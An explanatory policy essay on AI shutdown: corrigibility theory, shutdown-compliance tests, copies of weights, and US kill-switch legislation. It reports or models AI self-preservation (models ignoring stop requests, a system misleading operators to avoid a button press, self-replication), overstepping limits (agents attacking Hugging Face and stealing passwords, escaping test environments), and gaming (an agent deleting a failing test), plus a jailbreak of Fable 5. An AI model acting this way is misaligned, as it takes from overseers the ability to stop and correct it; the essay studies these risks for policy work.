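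Only the extreme cases are simple. The assistant can always defer to the human if she knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. The second case is more worrying for advanced AI, since a system that reads every log on a network may know much more than the person at the switch. Bypassing the human helps in these examples only because the assistant has exactly her goal. A regulator has no way to confirm that about a real system, and a system with a different goal could use its extra knowledge against the human.

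### Paying a system to accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It must tolerate their attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating them, tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. *Human Control* (2023) treats the decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself, and counts a system as shut down only if any subagents have stopped too. By that standard, an agent that stops on command but leaves a copy working on another server hasn't shut down.

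Even a shutdown button is difficult to design. Soares and colleagues consider a system that receives one payoff for its ordinary work if nobody presses the button and another for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose its work is worth 100 and it expects a 50% chance of a press. It can also give up 5 of that 100 to change the chance to 10% or 90%, perhaps by misleading its operators.

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
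|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **55** | 86.5 | 18.5 |
| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 | **125** | 100.5 | 144.5 |

When the payoff for shutting down is 10, the system does best by preventing its operators from pressing the button. When it is 150, the system does best by getting them to press it, and it might do something harmful just to alarm them into doing so. It does best by leaving the button alone only when the two payoffs match.

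Utility indifference means giving an AI the same payoff whether it is switched off or left running. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. A very capable AI could try to take control of the explosives or the person, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the explosion.

In the middle row of the table, though, the indifferent system's expected payoff is 100 whether or not the button works. It wouldn't give up even one unit of its work to repair a broken button, so it would fail part of the definition of corrigibility. The developers also have to set the payoff correctly. If they underestimate what the system could achieve by staying on, they recreate the first row.

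A developer could penalise an AI system for interfering with its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues object that the system would still gain from avoiding shutdown, so it would look for methods the penalty didn't cover. They wanted a design that removes this incentive, and in 2015 they knew of none that met all their requirements.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Thornley proves three theorems about systems that needn't maximise a utility function. Under the first, a system that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. This result depends on conditions that sound harmless, such as that the system's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that it plans by predicting its own later choices. The system also has to care only about the results of interfering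 with the button, not about the interference itself.

The second theorem suggests that a system discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third concerns patience, or how much a system values later results compared with earlier ones. A more patient system will give up more now to control the button later. Suppose a system produces one unit of value a day and counts each day's output as worth 90% of the previous day's. It would give up as much as nine units today to avoid certain shutdown tomorrow. If it counted each day at 99%, it would give up as much as 99. Developers want patient systems for long projects, but patience also makes a system willing to give up more to avoid shutdown.

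Thorstad thinks the theorems leave out what happens when someone asks the system to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the ground than leave it, but drops it when told. Similarly, a system might generally prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop on request, either because the request is evidence of danger or because the system cares about people's wishes. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the theorems to predict catastrophe. But it assumes that the system cares about the right things, and an off switch is supposed to protect people when it doesn't.

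Each theorem also suggests a possible solution, since a system that doesn't interfere with its shutdown button must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions. Thornley's own proposal relies on incomplete preferences. A system has a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither, even after one is slightly improved, whereas an indifferent system would then choose the improved option. Thornley wants systems to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such a system would prefer a good week's work to a bad one, but it would have no preference between a good week and a bad month, so it would have no reason to give anything up to run longer.

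Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained simple agents this way. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button that made the game last longer. They learned to choose between the short and long games almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either one.

An agent that picks evenly between short and long games will sometimes stop when continuing would be much better. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, it averages about 50, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Thorstad argues that this loss has no upper limit and may be unnecessary if shutdown resistance turns out to be rare. A developer might accept the loss in a dangerous system, but customers would notice if an agent abandoned half its long projects.

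*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. It adds a shutdown instruction to a game in which the system has to learn the human preferences it serves, and requires that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown don't affect each other. This makes the goal more precise, but developers would still have to show that training a large model had achieved it.

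### What a regulator may assume

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, and researchers disagree about whether this shows self-preservation or confusion about conflicting instructions. Thorstad finds the evidence for self-preservation weak, partly because clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. The distinction matters for forecasting how future systems will behave, but it matters less in an emergency, since a model that keeps running out of confusion can do as much damage as one trying to preserve itself.

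More recent results on ordinary stop requests are fairly reassuring about most models. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven models on three sets of software tasks and found that they failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine, and some of those cited unfinished work.

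A rate of 0.3% is still too high for a large group of agents. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each independently had a 0.3% chance of ignoring a stop request, the chance that at least one would carry on is

1 − 0.997^700 ≈ 88%

A second request might stop the rest, and agents built on the same model may not fail independently. But the tests could also understate the problem. Biyani and colleagues measured what a model does after it receives a shutdown request, so they would have counted a model as fully compliant if it had talked its operator out of making the request. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and a model that acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more.

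Relying on an AI system to cooperate with shutdown requests also gives saboteurs a way to stop it. When the models could not check who had sent a request, Qwen's failure rate on one set of tasks rose to 47.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied much more often, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 unauthorised requests. A company that asks its agents to stop therefore needs to give them a way to verify the request, or it will have to choose between agents that ignore real orders and agents that anyone can switch off.

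None of these theories gives regulators a property they can certify. The off-switch game requires a model to have the right goal and enough uncertainty, utility indifference requires correctly matched payoffs, and Thornley's proposal requires preferences that researchers have so far produced mainly in simple agents. An inspector can't confirm any of these by examining a frontier model, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence when the model may recognise that it is being tested. The safe assumption is that a model might not cooperate, so regulators can't count a switch that needs its cooperation as a safeguard.

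Cooperation is still useful because an agent that stops when asked can save its work and close its connections properly. A company might therefore ask first, then cut off the agent's computing power and credentials 30 seconds later, whatever the agent replies. The cut-off has to be outside the model's reach, and a regulator should count only the cut-off as the emergency stop. An inspector could test it by having the company instruct the agents in a drill to ignore every request to stop. If any agents are still running when the time limit expires, the company's shutdown procedure depends on their cooperation.

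## Shutting down a model that many parties hold

A cut-off that a model can't access works only on machines whose owner is willing to use it. Once other parties hold copies, shutting the model down requires finding every holder and getting each one to shut down its copies.

### How copies spread

Products built on a developer's interface are the easiest to stop, because they don't contain the model. A travel company's chatbot, for example, may send each question to the developer's servers and display the answer. Even if ten thousand products depend on the model this way, the developer can stop it in all of them by refusing their requests.

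A developer may also sell its model through several cloud providers, each with copies of the weights in its own data centres. The developer has to stop the model at every provider, so the shutdown takes as long as the slowest provider. If three providers finish within half an hour and a fourth takes six hours, the model keeps running for six hours.

Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that a developer can remotely stop a licensed copy on a customer's own server only if it can connect to the machine and the customer hasn't disabled the control. A bank may keep the machine off the internet to protect its data, which also blocks the stop command. The developer then has to phone the bank and rely on its staff to stop the model.

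Customers often fine-tune their copies, which means training them further on a smaller set of data. The hash of a file changes if even one weight changes, so a host that searches its disks for the original file's hash will miss a fine-tuned copy. The extra training may also have removed the fault that led to the shutdown, or made it worse. A shutdown order therefore has to specify whether it covers fine-tuned copies, and somebody has to test any that their owners claim are safe.

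Anyone can download published weights, and the developer usually doesn't know who has done so. A thief who takes unpublished weights has a stronger reason to hide their copy than someone who downloads published ones. Police can seize the stolen copy if they find it, but if the thief posts it online, the model becomes as widely available as an open-weight one.

Finally, an AI system might copy itself to other machines. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models' success rate on its tests of self-replication skills had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests measured separate skills in controlled settings, so a high score doesn't mean a model could spread across the real internet. But if a model did spread, the owners of the machines might not know they held a copy.

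### The chance that everyone complies

If each of n holders complies with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is p^n. For 100 holders who each comply with probability 99%, this is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

There is a 63% chance that at least one copy keeps running, although on average only one holder in 100 fails to comply.

| Number of holders | Chance that all comply, if each does so with probability 99% | The same, with probability 99.9% |
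|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% |

With 100 holders, making each one ten times less likely to fail raises the chance of a complete stop from 37% to 90%. Having only five holders from the start raises it to 95% without making any of them more reliable.

A 99% compliance rate is also optimistic, because a willing holder may not know how to stop the model. Kiteworks, a company that sells data security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Of these, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

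The calculation assumes that holders act independently, but those in one country may all comply because the same court can punish them, or all refuse because their government tells them to. It also covers only the holders on the list, and a single unknown copy makes a complete stop impossible even if every listed holder complies.

### When stopping most copies is enough

Suppose three cloud providers do 90% of the computing for a model and 97 small holders do the rest. Suppose also that criminals are using the model to make fraudulent phone calls. Each machine can make only a limited number of calls an hour, so stopping the three providers would prevent about 90% of the calls, even if all the other holders ignored the order.

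But if the danger is that the model can give a terrorist working instructions for a biological weapon, the terrorist needs only one copy of the model and one good answer. Removing 90% of the computing power would at most delay that answer.

Many dangers fall between these two. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each try to break into a power company's network, and each has a 1% chance of success. At least one is almost certain to get in. Stopping 90% of them leaves 100 copies and a 63% chance of a break-in, while stopping 99% leaves ten copies and a chance of about 10%. Most of the benefit comes from finding the last few copies, which are the hardest to find.

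A partial stop can also gain time when copies are likely to come back. If the number of remaining copies doubles every week, because people reinstall the model or because it copies itself, removing 90% of them delays the growth by

log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings

or about 23 days. Removing 99% gains about 47 days. That is worth having if the power company uses the time to repair its network.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

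A developer that takes down a model's download page still can't delete the copies on other people's disks. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run it on a single server with eight AI chips, without the developer's permission or an internet connection. If the developer's software checks for a stop signal, they can run the same weights with other software that doesn't.

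In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the requests didn't affect copies that people had already saved.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" of any model that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) limits a full shutdown to training and to the copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the bill didn't attempt to recall copies outside developers' control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of a June draft, reassured open-source programmers that the models they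 download wouldn't contain a permanent kill switch.

For published models, the bill relied on a check before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and its testing had to account for what other people might do to the model afterwards. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer couldn't release the model. This was the right time to intervene, because a developer can't undo publication.

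However, the bill left a gap for privately modified copies. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a developer with its own shutdown duty. A bank that spent $50,000 retraining a copy on its own servers would have had no such duty, and neither would the original developer for that copy, because the bank controlled it.

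California then dropped the shutdown requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, doesn't require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down a model. Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026 with an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The state report that followed in November acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are difficult to stop, according to Al Bayan.

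### How long a stop on a closed model matters

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a government shuts down a closed model two months after its release because it is too good at finding software flaws, an open-weight model with similar abilities may be only two months away. The estimate is an average for general ability, so the lag could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous ability.

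The lag matters much less if the problem is a fault in one model. For example, a government might stop a model for repeatedly escaping its test environment. The stop would still be useful if a rival matched the model's abilities four months later without having the same fault.

The US export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June targeted a general ability. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, released comparable open models within days. He accepted that this didn't prove they were as good as Mythos, but argued that export controls could provide only "friction and time" and that the evidence already showed other models catching up. UK AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten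 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but they show that Anthropic wasn't the only company with this ability.

The British government used a similar argument when it rejected calls for a national kill switch. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that it "cannot simply turn AI off", because someone could develop and host the same model elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. This is a good reason not to rely on a national switch for permanent protection, but a delay could still help, since defenders can fix many flaws in two months if they know where to look.

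### The case for open weights

One argument for open weights is that nobody else can switch them off. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the model if the developer goes bankrupt, the internet connection fails or a foreign government orders a shutdown. Users in Britain lost Mythos and Fable without warning because of a decision in Washington, which Mondaq treats as a threat to Britain's technological independence.

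Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings without asking the developer. Small companies can adapt the model cheaply, and a hospital can run it on site without sending patient records elsewhere.

Whether these benefits justify publication depends mainly on what the model adds to what people can already download. If ten equally capable models are available, publishing another adds little danger. Publishing the first open model that could give expert help with a weapon to a novice would add much more. A developer that isn't sure whether its model can give such help should delay publication, since it can still publish later.

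### Duties on hosts and customers

A cloud provider can stop a copy of the model on its machines even if the customer refuses. To do this quickly, it needs to know who its customers are and which machines run the model. The June draft of SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify such customers, ask about their business purpose, keep access records for seven years, and be able to shut down any computing used to train a covered model.

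These duties applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a model that the bill covered. A server with eight H100 chips, working at 40% of full speed, would take almost 1,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so someone running a stolen model on it would have been far below the threshold. A rule aimed at people who run copies has to cover small customers too, which means collecting information about many more people who have done nothing wrong.

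Hosts would also have trouble recognising the model. The security technology that stops a cloud provider from reading a bank's data also stops it from seeing which model the bank is running. Customer identification doesn't help much if a thief uses a shell company or somebody else's account. Host duties are more useful for cutting off a known customer who is slow to act than for finding a hidden copy. The proposed chip licences could also apply to machines outside the cloud.

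Contracts can give a developer some control over copies on customers' own servers. The developer could supply encrypted weights with a key that the developer has to renew every week. The contract could also require the customer to stop the model within an hour of a notice, keep someone on call and take part in drills. But a customer with physical access to the machine might extract the weights, and suing over a broken contract takes much longer than an emergency lasts.

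Staged release keeps the number of holders small until a developer knows more about its model. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months and watching for misuse between releases. A developer could offer a model through its interface first, then license copies to selected customers, and publish the weights last. It could withdraw the model fairly easily during the first stage and less easily during the second.

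Access through an interface won't reveal dangers that appear only after someone retrains the model, because users can't freely change the weights. Outside testers would need to try retraining it before the final stage of release. Competition also discourages long delays, since a developer that waits six months can be overtaken by a rival whose open model is four months behind.

### Identifying agents

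Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying AI agents securely, including tamper-proof logs of what agents do, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Organisations would keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, and be able to revoke an agent's access at any time, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

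A company can have an agent without knowing it, because an employee may have started one without telling anyone or a supplier may have included one in its software. A shutdown order can't solve this problem by itself. An inventory would help, because a company that finds these agents in advance can disconnect them in an emergency.

A thief won't register a stolen model, but identifiers could still limit what the model can do. If a bank's network admits only agents with a valid identity, an unidentified agent can't use the network, wherever the agent runs. The protection fails if the agent steals an identity, much as OpenAI's agents stole passwords in July. Revoking an agent's access to one network also doesn't stop the model from running, so the agent can try other networks.

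### Last resorts

If all these measures failed, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure that the copies run on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three ways to do this. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and it considers options that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice.

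One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a very large area. This would also disable hospitals, water supplies and the communications people would need to organise a response. A shielded data centre with its own generators might survive.

Another option is to shut down the global internet. The network has so many alternative routes that this would be close to impossible, according to 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI*. Even if it worked, copies could keep running on machines that had lost their connection, and engineers could no longer send those machines a stop command.

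The remaining option is a specialised "tool AI" that would track down the rogue system or take over the computing power it needs. It would have to enter millions of computers that belong to other people. Its makers would also need a reliable way to stop it afterwards, which is the same problem the rogue system posed.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that the study found none of the three options reliable, and that each could cause catastrophic collateral damage. They make sense only if the alternative is worse. A government would do better to limit the number of copies beforehand.

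It would also need to know whose system it was fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. In July, nobody could have known which model to stop until OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face.

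### What a shutdown costs the people who depend on a model

A software failure in July 2024 gives some idea of the disruption a shutdown could cause. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined.

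An AI shutdown would be easier to reverse than the CrowdStrike outage, because it wouldn't damage customers' computers and the developer could restore the service from its own servers. But CrowdStrike knew within hours what had gone wrong, while investigators might need weeks to decide that a dangerous model was safe to restart. The shutdown would also affect every customer at once.

A shutdown is harder to justify when it doesn't reach every holder of the model. Suppose a shutdown would cost $5 billion and would certainly prevent a possible harm of $500 billion. On money alone, it is worth ordering if the chance of the harm is above 1%. For a harm of $10 billion, the chance has to be above 50%. If other holders keep running the model and the shutdown prevents only half of the expected harm, these thresholds double, and the shutdown is never worthwhile for the smaller harm.

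A shutdown meant to protect computer networks could also slow the work of protecting them, because defenders would lose the model too. Krikorian wrote that Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, by its own count, and 97 of the flaws had patches. Most of the flaws weren't working methods of attack, and there were too few people to fix them, so keeping the model on wouldn't have solved the problem by itself.

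Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single frontier model. He advises companies to list the processes that rely on AI and prepare a fallback for the most important ones. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, suggests finding alternative models in advance.

This is sensible advice for each company, but it may fail if they all follow it at once. Suppose the stopped model handled 40% of all AI use, and its rivals handled the other 60% at 80% of their capacity. The rivals could take on another 15% of all AI use, or three-eighths of the displaced work. Without an agreed order of priority, a hospital might have to compete for that capacity with companies that write advertisements. Falling back to an older version would help only if the developer had kept enough machines ready to run it.

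Shutting down a model is harder still when critical infrastructure relies on it, because power grids and financial systems depend on one another, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt such services. A developer might therefore exempt hospitals and power companies, but every exemption leaves copies running that agents could try to reach. It would be safer to give these customers a restricted version beforehand, which would run on isolated machines without web access and act only with a person's approval. A hospital could then keep using it to sort patients for a few days while staff prepared to do the work on paper.

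## Government power to order a shutdown

A developer deciding whether to shut down its own model will consider its own losses first. The people the model might harm and the hospitals that would lose the service have no say. A shutdown order gives the decision to a public authority, which commands the company to stop the model and can punish it for refusing. As of late November 2026, no US law written for AI gave any official that power, but in June the federal government had used an export law to take two frontier models out of public use.

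### The suspension of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive required it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Both products used the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a smaller group.

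National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive, and describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law can apply to people inside the country because it treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export. Anthropic's statement says the government cited "national security authorities" but doesn't name a specific provision.

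The directive didn't order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed. New sessions ran on the user's default model or on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 9to5Mac reported.

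Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

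Access began to return on July 1, 19 days after the directive, once the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Zafar (2026) noted the same day, in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, that the department still hadn't explained why it imposed them.

As Anthropic described it, the directive dealt only with access to the models. It didn't require the company to stop training, secure the weights or keep its American staff from using the models. It would have done little about a model attacking other computers from inside Anthropic's network. It was still a remarkable exercise of power, because with one letter on a Friday evening, and with no hearing or published evidence, the government removed a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

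*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that companies and officials need a more stable regulatory system. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Six weeks after the directive, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed such a process in the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which they introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

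The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an interface or hosted service, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A cloud provider that sells access to someone else's model could therefore be covered. The bill exempts organisations that use or offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

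The revenue test is ambiguous. Read literally, it requires the $500 million to come from the model in question. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer might owe no duties for it until 2028. An unreleased model, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, would have no revenue. But a court could decide that a company qualifies through any of its large models and then owes duties for all of them. The Secretary has to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and could settle the question then.

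A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. It would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which is one of these:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down the model, or interference with it;
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
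- the model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The Secretary can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable".

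The department must then verify the stop through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This duty is much stronger than anything in California's SB 53, but it begins only when the company confirms that it has complied. If the company says nothing, the department must rely on its general powers to investigate and demand documents.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a request that gets no answer counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also doesn't say when an order ends, and it gives no right of appeal to a hospital that loses its software.

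### Two incidents the bill might miss

Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 suspension and the attack on Hugging Face. As drafted, the bill might not have applied to either incident.

The government's apparent concern about Fable 5 was that people could bypass its safeguards. Nobody had reported deaths or $100 million in damage, and misuse by a person doesn't amount to a model sabotaging its own shutdown. The closest fit is loss of control, since a jailbroken model arguably pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. But the only demonstration Anthropic described found a few minor flaws, and the company could have argued that the demonstration was a test.

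That matters because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a "controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out of that environment. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, includes a test that has gone wrong.

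Some exclusion for testing makes sense, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and companies would test less if every success could lead to a shutdown order. But the exclusion should end when a model reaches a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to take part. With that limit, honest testing would be protected and the shutdown power would still have covered the attack in July.

Another gap is that the emergency power applies only after an incident "has occurred". The words "credible risk" appear only in a list of graduated measures that the Secretary must consider asking companies to build. The power is therefore narrower than Brad Carson, whose organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, described when he said the bill would let the government act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

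Whether the Secretary could act before anyone is hurt depends on the danger. If a model hides its actions from a monitor, it has already caused a covered incident, so the Secretary could act. But a model may give a terrorist working instructions for a biological weapon without hiding anything or resisting anyone. Unless the Secretary could call that a loss of control, the government would have to wait until the weapon had killed 10 people or done $100 million in damage.

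The definition of loss of control has the opposite problem, because it sets no minimum level of harm. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test. The agent has pursued a goal nobody intended. If agents do something like this in one of every 10,000 tasks, and a company's customers give them five million tasks a day, the company could have to send the government 500 incident reports a day. The bill excuses minor violations by companies but not minor misbehaviour by models.

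The Secretary couldn't reasonably shut down a model over a deleted test, because the order has to be proportionate. But almost every large developer would have a covered incident almost every day, so requiring an incident would do little to limit when the Secretary could intervene. Requiring serious harm, or credible evidence that serious harm is likely soon, would improve both ends of the definition.

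The bill also puts its deadlines in the wrong order. The rule requiring a shutdown capability is due 90 days after enactment, but the department's technical standards for shutdowns, which are voluntary, aren't due until day 180. In the meantime, a company could build a switch that depends on the same administrator account as the model it is supposed to stop. Ninety days is also very short for a federal rule, which normally goes through public comment first. Publishing the standards before the rule would let companies follow them from the start instead of having to rebuild their switches later.

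### Why $20 million a day is too little

A company that breaks the Act's ordinary duties could owe up to $2 million a day. For violating the emergency provisions, including by ignoring a shutdown order, the maximum is $20 million a day. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That is

$65 billion / 365 ≈ $178 million a day

The larger penalty would therefore equal about 11% of the company's daily revenue, or 2 hours and 42 minutes' worth. The smaller one would equal about 16 minutes' worth.

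An order might cover only one model. If that model brought in 40% of the company's revenue, it would earn about $71 million a day. A company that kept it running for 30 days would take in $2.1 billion, before costs, and owe at most $600 million. The daily penalty exceeds a model's daily revenue only if the model earns less than $7.3 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.95 billion for this company, or about 98 days of the maximum American penalty.

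A company that openly ignores a shutdown order is almost certain to be caught, so the penalty doesn't have to make up for a low chance of detection. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply. Judges can keep raising fines for contempt until a company obeys, which is probably a bigger threat than the penalty in the bill. But getting a court order takes time, and in an emergency the model would keep running in the meantime. An hourly penalty set as a share of revenue would give the company a reason to obey before a judge got involved.

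The bill also has an exception that could cancel the penalty. It doesn't count a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a company receives an order, finds that its switch doesn't work and takes 29 days to repair it. The company could argue that it owes nothing, instead of up to $580 million. This exception is reasonable for a late form or a broken reporting tool, but it shouldn't apply to a failure to carry out an emergency order, because it would help the companies that had prepared worst.

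### Who would decide under the alternatives

| Measure | Who decides | On what evidence | Review | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgment | No government order to review | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |
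| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | A court, after the order takes effect | Not yet a bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgment | No government order to review | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Depends on the measure | EU courts | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

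Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would have let the company decide whether to use the shutdown switch. This avoids giving officials a power they could misuse, and it is consistent with polling of voters. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, which isn't the same as supporting government orders. But the switch only helps if the company uses it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test that set off an alert in June, and they decided they didn't need to.

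The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would combine a power to suspend models with licensed outside auditors, so an official could base an order on the findings of an auditor who had already examined the model. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, said the attack on Hugging Face could be the first of several escalating accidents. Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June. Any shutdown power needs similar incident reporting so that officials know when to respond.

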